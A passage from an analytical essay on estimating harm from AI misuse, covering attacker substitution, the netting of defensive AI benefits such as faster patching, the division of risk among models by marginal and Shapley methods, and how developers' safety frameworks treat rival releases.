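V is the value that attackers expect from a method, and k measures how strongly they respond to differences in value. If V is expected harm and k is 0.5, the example becomes:

| Y's chance of success | Share using Y | Harm through Y | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 4% | 38% | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 92% | 9.2 | 9.6 |

When Y's chance of success doubles from 2% to 4%, harm from Y quadruples but total harm hardly changes, because the attackers who switch to Y give up a method that worked about as well.

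The difficulty is finding V, which depends on what attackers want. In the original example, three aims give three different answers:

| What the attacker wants | Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best chance of success | 5 (X) | 5 (X) | 0 |
| The most harm on average | 5 (X) | 10 (Y) | 5 |
| The largest possible harm, however unlikely | 2 (Y) | 10 (Y) | 8 |

Criminals who want money usually need a reliable income and don't benefit from the victim's other losses. A group that wants attention may choose whatever makes the news. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) points out that hostage takers who value publicity can gain even if negotiations fail. Attackers who want mass death are closer to the last two rows.

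The time an attempt takes also matters. If an attempt with X takes a month and one with Y takes a year, the attacker can expect 60 units of harm from a year of X, so he won't be tempted to switch if AI raises the expected harm from an attempt with Y to 10 units.

Attackers also act on what they believe. If the attacker thinks AI has raised Y's chance of success to 10% when it is still 2%, he switches and expected harm falls from 5 to 2. If AI does raise Y's chance of success but he never hears about it, he doesn't switch and expected harm stays at 5.

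### Terrorists and airport security

Economists have studied this kind of choice in terrorism for decades. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes models in which a government acts first and terrorists choose their attacks in response.

The best-known data concern metal detectors, which US airports installed from January 1973 and airports elsewhere soon adopted. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a model in which the number of attacks of each type can depend on recent numbers of the other types, and tested whether the numbers shifted when a policy began.

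Sandler reports that after the detectors arrived, there were 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but almost 12 more hostage incidents away from aircraft and 7 more assassinations. Those three changes add up to about five more incidents per quarter, although threats and attacks on diplomats also fell. After the US fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets also fell, from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the compounds increased.

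Sandler concludes that terrorists switched to attacks that harmed society more. The counts alone can't show this, because a hijacking may involve 150 hostages while an assassination may kill one person. The method also can't fully separate the effect of the detectors from the effects of anything else that changed in early 1973.

There is little other evidence to check these results against. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, they pooled five studies of airport security and found about 6 fewer hijackings per period, 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, and no statistically significant change in the total. Four of the five used data from 1968 to 1988, so the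 studies are far from independent.

However, a later study, *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018), found that tighter security inside the US after September 2001 did not push attacks onto American targets abroad.

### Ordinary crime

Displacement is less common in ordinary crime than many people assume. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Most of the evaluations checked for displacement in several ways, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the breakdown:

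| What offenders might change | Checks | Checks that found displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% |
| Target | 80 | 33% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% |
| Time | 31 | 36% |
| All | 572 | 26% |

In 27% of the checks, crime also fell somewhere the project had not targeted, perhaps because offenders overestimated its reach. The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented.

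These results are only loosely relevant to AI misuse, because nearly half of the checks were for crime moving to another place and few were for offenders changing tactics. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that researchers may miss offenders who move to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

Its explanation of who switches is more useful. Career criminals and people who need money are more likely to look for another crime than casual offenders, who often stop. Offenders also prefer targets and tactics they already know, and learning a new skill takes effort. AI could reduce that effort, so attackers with access to a capable model will probably switch more easily than the offenders in these studies.

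### Ransomware gangs that stop locking computers

Ransomware gangs are professionals who want money, so they will probably switch methods readily. Many companies now keep good backups and can restore locked computers without paying. In response, some gangs have switched from locking computers to stealing data and threatening to publish it.

The size of this shift varies between companies' records. Claims Journal (2026) reports that at the insurer Resilience, demands over stolen data alone rose from 49% of extortion claims in the first half of 2025 to 65% in the second. Google's threat analysts told CyberScoop that theft-only cases grew from around 2% of the financially motivated incidents they observed in 2020 to more than 15% in 2025. At Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, 68% of cases in the last quarter of 2025 still involved locking data through encryption. The three companies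 have different clients, and Google's totals include incidents other than extortion.

A rising share of theft-only attacks does not prove that gangs switched methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Increasingly Shun Encryption in Favour of Pure Data Theft and Extortion* reports research by the security companies Symantec and Carbon Black in which theft-only attacks grew immensely while traditional ransomware attacks stayed stable. If 100 gangs keep locking computers and the number that only steal data rises from 50 to 150, the theft-only share goes from 33% to 60% although no gang has changed its method. In that case, all the harm from the new attacks is additional, so the analyst should subtract nothing from it.

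Victims can respond too. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows one gang, CL0P, through a series of mass data thefts:

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Estimated share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| March 2023 | 100–150 | Nearly 20% |
| Mid-2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% |
| 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded |

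The mid-2023 campaign affected so many organisations that it may still have had the most paying victims, about 50 to 75. But after the poor results since then, Coveware expects gangs to return to encryption. Its latest figures only partly support this forecast. Theft-only victims paid slightly more often than victims overall (about 25% compared with about 20%), but the largest payments came from companies that could not restore their systems.

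A gang's change of method matters because the gang's income differs from the victim's loss. In SaferAI's estimate, recovery costs made up 80% of the average loss, and they should be lower if the computers keep working. Suppose locking a company's computers earns a gang 3 and costs the victim 10, while theft alone earns 2 and costs the victim 4. AI then helps the gang find more valuable data, so theft earns 4 and costs the victim 8, and the gang switches to theft. A chain that covers only theft shows harm rising from 0 to 8, but total harm falls from 10 to 8, and blocking the AI's help would raise it back to 10.

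SaferAI's ransomware scenario covers only groups that do both. If a group stopped locking computers, it would drop out of that chain, and the estimate would fall by all the harm it used to do, even though the group was still attacking companies.

### Brown and Cox's objection

Brown and Cox think fixed attack probabilities are unsuitable for modeling opponents who react to the defender. Suppose the defender's experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be prepared, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. He always chooses the third, so the experts' two top-ranked attacks never happen.

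Their objection also holds without a leak. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each to 200,000. In a standard analysis, the attacker chooses B. But suppose he can find out in advance whether B would work, and falls back on A if it wouldn't.

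| Defence | Lives saved if he always uses B | Lives saved if he can check B first |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Light protection against both | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The better defence changes because there is now a 40% chance that the attacker will turn to A. If his research were less informative, so that B still looked better to him whatever he found, the standard recommendation would be correct.

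The example also shows a kind of uplift that a chain for either plan would leave out. With no defence, checking B first raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 60% to 72% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), even though neither plan has become easier. An AI model that only helped attackers judge which plan would work could add harm in the same way.

Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities that are plausible given what the attacker might know, then choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. If the attacker might choose either plan and succeed, light protection against both limits deaths to 200,000, while protecting against the wrong one allows a million. This method avoids relying on a single guess, but it can give a lot of weight to an unlikely attack that the analyst leaves on the list.

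Ezell and Collins (2011) replied in *Letter to the Editor* that intelligence analysts who estimate the probability of an attack already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have.

A defender who knows that the attacker can check B, but not what he will find, can still assign a 60% chance to B and a 40% chance to a switch to A. These ordinary probabilities give the right answer, but only if the defender knows that the check is possible and recalculates when defences change. Brown and Cox accept that decision trees and game trees can represent this. Their examples are a strong argument against keeping attack probabilities fixed, but a weaker one against using probabilities at all.

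Models of AI misuse mostly don't allow for attackers switching methods. Righetti cites this objection but uses a chain anyway. The literature he draws on recommends simple models, qualitative discussion and a representative range of expert opinion, which are sensible precautions but don't deal with switching. His attempt rates do not depend on the attacker's other options, and he leaves other biological attacks to separate analyses. Murray and colleagues also give each of their nine cyber scenarios its own number of groups, with no rule for moving between them.

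### When switching changes the answer

A simple correction is often enough. If d is the share of new attempts at Y that replace attempts at X, the harm added by each new attempt is:

(p × h for Y) − d × (p × h for X)

In the first example, d was 1 and the result was 5. If half of the new attempts came from people who would otherwise have done nothing, the result would be 7.5.

The analyst can ignore displacement when the old method does very little harm compared with the new one. In Righetti's model, AI raises the number of attempts to start an epidemic from about 2.6 to 5.2 a year. Even if every extra attempt replaced an attack that would have killed ten people, displacement would prevent only 26 deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 that AI adds in the model.

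Switching matters much more in cybercrime, where the same people can choose among several profitable attacks. SaferAI's estimates imply that each group in its ransomware scenario causes about $10m of harm a year before AI (200 attempts × 6.4% × $815,000). If AI raises the number of groups from 10 to 18, the eight new groups seem to add $80m a year. But if they all switched from equally harmful attacks, the switch itself would add no harm, and only increases in how often groups attack, how often they succeed or how much damage they do would count as uplift. Adding up the increases across scenarios without accounting for switching can therefore exaggerate the total.

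Displacement can even make a defence counterproductive. In the earlier example, the attacker who wants the best chance of success keeps using X after AI has raised Y's chance of success to 10%. If the police make X impossible and he turns to Y, expected harm doubles from 5 to 10. A defence is most likely to backfire in this way when attackers care about something other than harm and the remaining method is much more destructive. Sandler argues that reducing attackers' resources avoids this problem because it should make every kind of attack less frequent.

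## Subtracting the harm that AI helps defenders prevent

The chain so far counts only what AI does for attackers. But a model that finds a software flaw for a criminal can also find it for the company that wrote the software, and the company can then fix it. Netting means subtracting the harm that AI helps defenders prevent from the harm that AI adds through misuse:

Net uplift = d × H₁ − H₀

Here d is the share of harm that remains once defenders use AI, and H₁ and H₀ are expected harm with and without AI, as before. Better defence, unlike a safeguard on the model, also stops attackers who never used AI, so net uplift can be negative.

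Defence can change every factor:

| Factor | Possible effect of defensive AI |
|---|---|
| Actor pool (N) | Some groups give up because attacks no longer pay |
| Attempt rate (a) | Falls for the same reason, or rises as groups try to keep up their income |
| Success probability (p) | Companies have fewer flaws and stop more intrusions early |
| Harm per success (h) | Intruders have less time to steal data, and victims recover sooner |

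Faster detection belongs in p if it stops an attack before it does any damage, and in h if it only limits the damage. An analyst who enters the whole benefit in both rows counts it twice.

Attackers could cancel much of the benefit of better defence by making more attempts. SaferAI estimated that a ransomware group needs 400 attempts a year to collect one ransom a month, if 10% of attempts succeed in breaking in. If defence cut that rate to 7%, the group would need 571 attempts. A group with time for the extra attempts would break into as many companies as before.

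### Full and partial adoption

In the toy case, AI raises an attack's chance of success from 5% to 8%. Suppose defensive AI cuts that chance by 30% at any company that adopts it. If every company does, the chance falls to 8% × 0.7 = 5.6%. If half do and attackers choose victims at random, the average chance is (0.5 × 5.6%) + (0.5 × 8%) = 6.8%. With the other factors kept at their values with AI, expected harm is $22.2m a year with full adoption and $26.9m with half, compared with $31.7m without the defence.

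The same defence lowers the success rate of attackers without AI from 5% to 3.5%. With full adoption, attackers' use of AI adds 2.1 percentage points (from 3.5% to 5.6%), which a perfect safeguard could still remove. The net effect of attackers' and defenders' use of AI together is an increase of only 0.6 points (from 5% to 5.6%).

If only half of attempts used AI, the average success rate would be 6.5% before the defence and 4.55% after it, below the original 5%. Defensive AI can therefore more than offset the attackers' gain even when its effect per attack is smaller than that of the attackers' AI.

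To bring harm back to the baseline, defence must cut it by a fraction 1 − 1/R, where R is the factor by which AI raises harm. If AI raises only the success probability, R is 1.6 and the required cut is 37.5%. For the whole toy chain, R is 3.17 and the required cut is 68%, because defence must also offset extra groups, extra attempts and larger losses.

### Attackers who look for unprotected victims

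The 6.8% assumes that attackers don't care which companies have the defence. If they do, its benefit shrinks:

| Companies with the defence | Attempts aimed at them | Overall success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | 6.8% | $26.9m |
| Half | A quarter | 7.4% | $29.3m |
| Half | None | 8% | $31.7m |
| All | All | 5.6% | $22.2m |

In the third row, the companies that adopted the defence are safe, but the total hasn't fallen. The few companies still without it may suffer many more break-ins. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, 100 of them unprotected, and attackers make 360 attempts a year. If attackers choose at random, the unprotected companies suffer about 3 of the 21 break-ins. If attackers choose only unprotected companies, those 100 suffer 29.

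Attackers can do this only if they can tell who is unprotected. They can often see from outside that a server runs old software, but they can't easily see how well a company watches its network. They may also prefer a well-defended company if it has more money. If attacks succeed 5.6% of the time against protected victims and 8% of the time against unprotected ones, a criminal does better by attacking a protected victim that would pay more than 1.43 times as much.

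### The time between finding a flaw and fixing it

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the owners of the affected computers install the fix. Until then, it may help attackers, who can use a published fix to locate the flaw.

Suppose 1,000 servers run software with a flaw. The software's maker publishes a fix, and every week half of the remaining servers install it. Once attackers know how to use the flaw, they have a 0.1% chance per day of breaking into each server that still has it. If they take two weeks to learn how, they start with 250 vulnerable servers and break into about 2.5. If AI lets them start on the day the fix is published, they break into about 10. To bring that back down to 2.5, owners would have to install fixes four times as fast.

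Attackers can already be very quick. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers began using a flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, about 90 minutes after WordPress released the fix on July 17. WordPress forced automatic updates. According to *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) by the security company Wordfence, its paying customers also got a firewall rule against the attack the same day, but free users were scheduled to get it on August 16.

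Whether looking for flaws reduces harm also depends on how likely an attacker would otherwise be to find them. Suppose an attacker who found a flaw first could use it secretly for 30 days, causing about 30 break-ins before anyone noticed, plus the 10 that follow the fix. If a defender finds it first, only the 10 that follow the fix occur. Looking for the flaw then reduces expected harm if the chance that an attacker would have found it is above 10/40, or 25%. As AI gets better at finding flaws, that chance rises and the argument for looking first gets stronger.

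### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, provides a real case. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced fixes on October 21 for two flaws that, under the right conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security company Calif found the first flaw in August, with help from an OpenAI model, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. A team at Wiz, Google's security company, independently found the flaws some weeks later, also with AI.

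Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says the PHP flaws were more than a decade old. Researchers had noticed worrying bugs in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. After Calif built working attacks, the plan was to get fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them, and little leaked.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the patches were released. Whittaker thinks that skilled attackers either stole the details or discovered the flaws themselves. The difference matters for calculating net harm, because the audit ended an attack already under way if they discovered the flaws themselves, but gave them the means to attack if they stole the details.

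Other evidence suggests that attackers would have found the flaws soon. Two teams found them within weeks of each other, and Constantin reports that Calif used only publicly available models. But Calif said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model, so not every attacker with the same model would have succeeded.

The feared wave of break-ins had not come by October 26. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses, and 35 successes against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. The 50,000 figure counts requests rather than separate attacks. One security company withdrew its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. The case therefore provides little evidence about the harm per success.

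An estimate of the benefit should also subtract the disruption caused by the response. European and British agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and many websites went offline before the fix was ready. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. If the attacks were never going to work on most servers, some of that disruption prevented no harm.

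Many servers still ran outdated versions after the release. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on November 19, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for the October flaws.

### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can give defenders more time by giving them access to a model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access".

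A hypothetical example shows how much a head start could help defenders. Suppose companies adopt defensive AI steadily over a year, until all of them have it. If attackers get the same model on the first day, their success rate falls from 8% to 5.6% over the year, averaging 6.8%. If attackers get the model six months later, their success rate averages 4.6% in the first half of the year and 6.2% in the second, or 5.4% overall. The head start removes about three-quarters of the first year's increase over the 5% baseline.

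If companies can't start adopting the model until attackers also have it, the delay only postpones the problem. The benefit therefore depends heavily on who is in the programme. Makers of widely used software can protect many others by fixing their products, which a company that secures only its own network doesn't do.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026. It estimated that the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence was less clear on the model's ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100m in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one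 minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program that several AI scanners had reportedly already examined.

An analyst who credited the whole 262% to the model would therefore overstate its defensive value. The clearest improvement was in the skill that attackers need. That skill also helps defenders, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves them from chasing false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that if such abilities became widely available, owners would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

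Finding more flaws doesn't mean fixing more, either. OpenAI says that finding flaws used to be the bottleneck, but that the number found now overwhelms defenders. If a team that receives and fixes 10 serious reports a month starts receiving 36 and still fixes 10, it will have 78 unfixed flaws after three months, and anyone who steals the list could use them to attack. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the programme behind the PHP audit, tries to avoid such a backlog by having engineers check the findings and help write the fixes.

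### Automated finding and patching

AI can write fixes too. The best-measured results come from a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the results of the final, in which seven teams' systems worked without human help on real software with planted flaws.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
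|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws fixed | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but the 43 flaws fixed are 68% of all 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a fix, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws in addition to the planted ones, and produced 11 fixes for them.

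The totals count a flaw if any of the seven teams found it, so a company using one system should expect to find fewer. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of AI credits for about 143 hours of work (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). The software also came with test programs that gave the systems a place to start. But the systems used AI models from mid-2025, and today's are far better.

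A 68% repair rate cuts the chance of a successful attack by less than 68%. Suppose 30% of break-ins depend on flaws of this kind, AI fixes 68% of those flaws, and half of companies install the fixes in time. The chance of a successful attack then falls by 0.3 × 0.68 × 0.5, or about 10%, from 8% to 7.2%. The reduction is even smaller if attackers who can't use one flaw use another.

Adoption has been the slowest part. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux. But Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems, some trusted their own staff, and others couldn't get permission. Operators still benefit when the teams fix free software already in their equipment, provided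 somebody updates the equipment.

### Why biology is slower

A software company can copy a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine needs trials and factories, and then people have to take it. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisations in Europe and America. Many people in poorer countries waited much longer. Detecting outbreaks better requires laboratories and staff in many places, and screening purchases works poorly if some suppliers don't take part.

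In Righetti's model, AI raises expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, so defences would have to cut deaths by 86% to return to the baseline. If AI led to vaccines and detection that reduced deaths by 20%, expected deaths would still be 11,200 a year. If those improvements took ten years to arrive, AI would add 120,000 expected deaths in the meantime.

However, the same vaccines would also work against natural epidemics. If natural epidemics killed an average of 100,000 people a year, cutting those deaths by 20% would save 20,000 people, more than the 12,000 deaths that AI adds through misuse. AI may save even more people by helping to find cancer drugs, but that does not lower any factor in the chain, and the people saved are mostly not those an attack would kill.

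### Whether to net at all

The argument for subtracting prevented harm is that a decision about a model affects its good and bad uses together. Suppose a model adds $21.7m a year in expected harm from misuse and prevents $25m a year through better defence. A regulator who looked only at misuse would block it, which would make expected harm $3.3m a year higher.

Opponents of netting answer that defenders might get much of the benefit without a public release. If they could get 80% of that $25m from older models or a restricted release, public release would add only $5m of defence against $21.7m of harm from misuse, leaving $16.7m of extra harm. This is a strong objection to careless netting, but analysts can meet it by comparing the release with the best realistic alternative instead of with a world that has no AI.

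Delayed benefits are harder to deal with. Suppose the model prevents no harm in its first year, $12.5m in its second and $25m in each later year, while misuse adds $21.7m of harm every year. The total harm prevented would not exceed the total harm added until the twelfth year, long after newer models had replaced this one. The benefits also depend on companies adopting the defence, whereas attackers can act without anyone's cooperation.

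Some people object even when the harm prevented exceeds the harm caused, because the victims of an attack gain nothing from protection that goes to others. The chain can't settle that moral question, but an analyst who keeps the two amounts separate can show who gains and who loses.

Murray and colleagues left defence out of SaferAI's nine cyber models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, though they say the models could include it. That expectation justifies a small defence term at first, but not leaving the term out indefinitely, especially in estimates for far more capable AI, which defenders would also have. The events of 2026 only partly support the expectation. As far as is known, defenders using AI found the PHP flaws first, but installing fixes is still slow. Money may help speed up installation, and Constantin reports that OpenAI has committed $1bn in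 subsidised access for defenders with few resources.

The most useful estimate gives the added harm and the prevented harm separately, with a date and a stated alternative for each. A favourable net figure doesn't justify dropping safeguards. In the $25m example, a safeguard that removed 80% of the misuse and 10% of the defensive benefit would raise the net saving from $3.3m to $18.2m a year.

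## Dividing the total among models and developers

The chain estimates the total harm from all the AI that attackers can use, but a developer has to decide whether to release one model. If attackers could use a rival's model instead, it isn't obvious how much of the total to attribute to each model.

Suppose models A and B are about equally capable. Each would add 20 units of harm a year if it were the only one available. Together they add 22, because most attackers need only one of them.

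### Three rules

The most common rule counts only the harm that a model adds to what already exists, called its marginal risk. If model A came out before model B, A adds 20 units of harm and B adds 2. Under this rule, only $6.7m of the increase in the toy case counted toward a company's newest model, because earlier models had already caused the rest.

The harm attributed to each model depends on when the analyst measures it. Once both models have been released, removing either one would prevent only 2 units of harm, so each developer can correctly say that its model adds 2. Neither developer's figure includes the other 18 units. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

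Another rule divides the total in proportion to use. If attackers use A in 75% of AI-assisted attacks and B in 25%, A gets 16.5 units and B gets 5.5. This requires records of which model each attacker used, which nobody can collect for open-weight models running on attackers' own computers. A model's share also doesn't show how much harm its removal would prevent. If A disappeared, most of its users would switch to B, and harm would fall by 2 units instead of 16.5.

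Shapley values remove the effect of the order of release. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. The analyst lists every order in which the models could have been released, works out what each model adds in each order, and averages the results for each model. A adds 20 units if it is released first and 2 if it is released second, so its Shapley value is 11, as is B's.

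The method also works for unequal models. Suppose a weaker model, C, would add 12 units if it were the only model available, but nothing once A or B is available.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Average | 9 | 9 | 4 |

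A quicker method gives the same result. Any of the three models could cause the first 12 units, so each gets 4. Only A or B could cause the next 8, so each gets another 4. The last 2 units require both A and B, so A and B get 1 more each. The shortcut is valuable because the full method needs a separate harm estimate for every combination of models, and 13 models have 8,191 combinations.

Shapley values depend on what counts as a separate model. If A's developer released an exact copy of A alongside A and B, the total would stay at 22, but A and its copy would get 14 units between them and B only 8. Treating all of a developer's models as one would give each developer 11 units again. Similarly, if ten rival developers released the same model, each would get a tenth of the harm, which could look small even if the total were enormous.

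Attackers can also combine models, and two models may then add more together than the sum of what each adds alone.

### Many small increases

A developer that counts only added risk can approve a model that is slightly more dangerous than the last one, and the next developer can then do the same. Suppose each of twelve releases raises expected harm in the toy case by 10%. Harm grows from $10m to $31.4m a year, nearly as large an increase as in the original example, though no single release adds more than $2.9m.

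The problem arises because the baseline rises with every release. If a regulator instead capped harm at 50% above the original $10m, the first four releases would raise it to $14.6m and the fifth would exceed the cap.

Tests may not detect the small increases in risk from one model to the next. Active Site's trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success, so a smaller trial could easily find no difference between each model and the one before it, even if the risk rose every time.

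### How developers have used comparisons

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a release decision based on added risk. Reflection rates Beam, its first open-weight model, "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rating means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, and does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

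Reflection's highest rating for cyberattacks, "Critical", also depends on what other models are available. To receive it, a model must contribute decisively to severe harm in a way that would not have been possible with a released open model or a poorly protected frontier one. A model could therefore lose this rating because a rival released an equally capable one.

Part of the evidence on biological weapons comes from a trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. An outside company recruited 20 people with no more than undergraduate-level education, none of it in science or engineering. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the model. An expert then scored each plan against 14 weighted criteria.

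| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined points. If this person had swapped groups with a Beam user who scored zero, and both had kept their scores, the means would have been 6.0 for Beam and 1.0 for Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and that the trial covered only one virus and did not measure practical skill or access to materials.

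Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material help, but the trial had no group without AI, so it did not measure uplift. The many zero scores suggest that novices got little out of either model in five hours, but with only ten people per group, this is weak evidence. If one of the ten scores above zero, the true share among similar people could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%.

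Reflection also ran benchmarks on Beam and 12 other open-weight models. Beam came eleventh on both biology tests that involve carrying out a task with software tools, but first, by 0.3 percentage points, on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens. These results are stronger evidence than the trial that Beam is within the existing range.

Meta used the same reasoning for Code World Model, a smaller open-weight model that writes code. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares it with the open models Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench puzzles, while the others solved between 7 and 11. It did no better than the others overall on the biology and chemistry tests. Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add meaningfully to the existing risks in these areas, and rated it "moderate"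 under its own framework.

Meta lists several limits, including the basic tools it gave the models and the lack of a realistic company network. These matter less for a comparison than for an absolute estimate, because they applied to all four models. More seriously, Meta did not retrain the models to remove their safeguards or improve their harmful abilities, as an attacker with the weights could. If such retraining improved Code World Model more than the others, the comparison would be wrong.

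Thinking Machines ran that test before releasing Inkling and a smaller version of it. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions retrained to comply with harmful requests remained comparable to existing open models. It calls the finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and the company also considered whether Inkling would make such capabilities easier to use.

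These cases also show that each release becomes part of the baseline for later ones. According to Zhang, OpenAI assessed gpt-oss-120b and concluded that releasing it could add new biological capabilities. Meta and Reflection have since compared their models with gpt-oss-120b. Reflection also compared Beam with Inkling, whose release was itself based on a comparison with earlier open models. None of these developers had to estimate the total, though the cases don't prove that it has risen much.

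### What company frameworks say about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its section on marginal risk, says that OpenAI may lower its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

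The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose A has safeguards that cut the harm it would cause alone from 20 units to 2, while B has none. With both available, the total is 20.2 units. Dropping A's safeguards would raise the total only to 22, and A's developer might not consider that increase meaningful. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival rules out dropping the safeguards entirely, but it sets a low standard if the rival has hardly any.

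Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The wording may soon change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*).

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The current version, from July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if others do not, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development. It does commit to staying in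 line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The change may be smaller than it looks. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic writes that the policy always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. GovAI prefers honesty about such limits to promises a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

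Anthropic reports absolute risk as well as added risk. According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its Risk Reports should be candid about models that pose a substantial absolute risk, even if they add little to what rivals' models already make possible. This helps guard against a rising baseline, because readers can see the absolute risk grow from one report to the next.

It is hard to predict how any of these clauses would work in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve developers' frameworks and found many commitments too vague to show what a company would do or whether it had complied.

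### Whether to count only added risk

The case for counting only added risk is that it measures what a decision changes. If attackers can already download A for free, withholding B prevents 2 units of harm out of 22. It also denies B to everyone with a legitimate use for it, including defenders. A developer that withheld B because of its Shapley value of 11 would give up those benefits to prevent 11 units of harm, but would prevent only 2.

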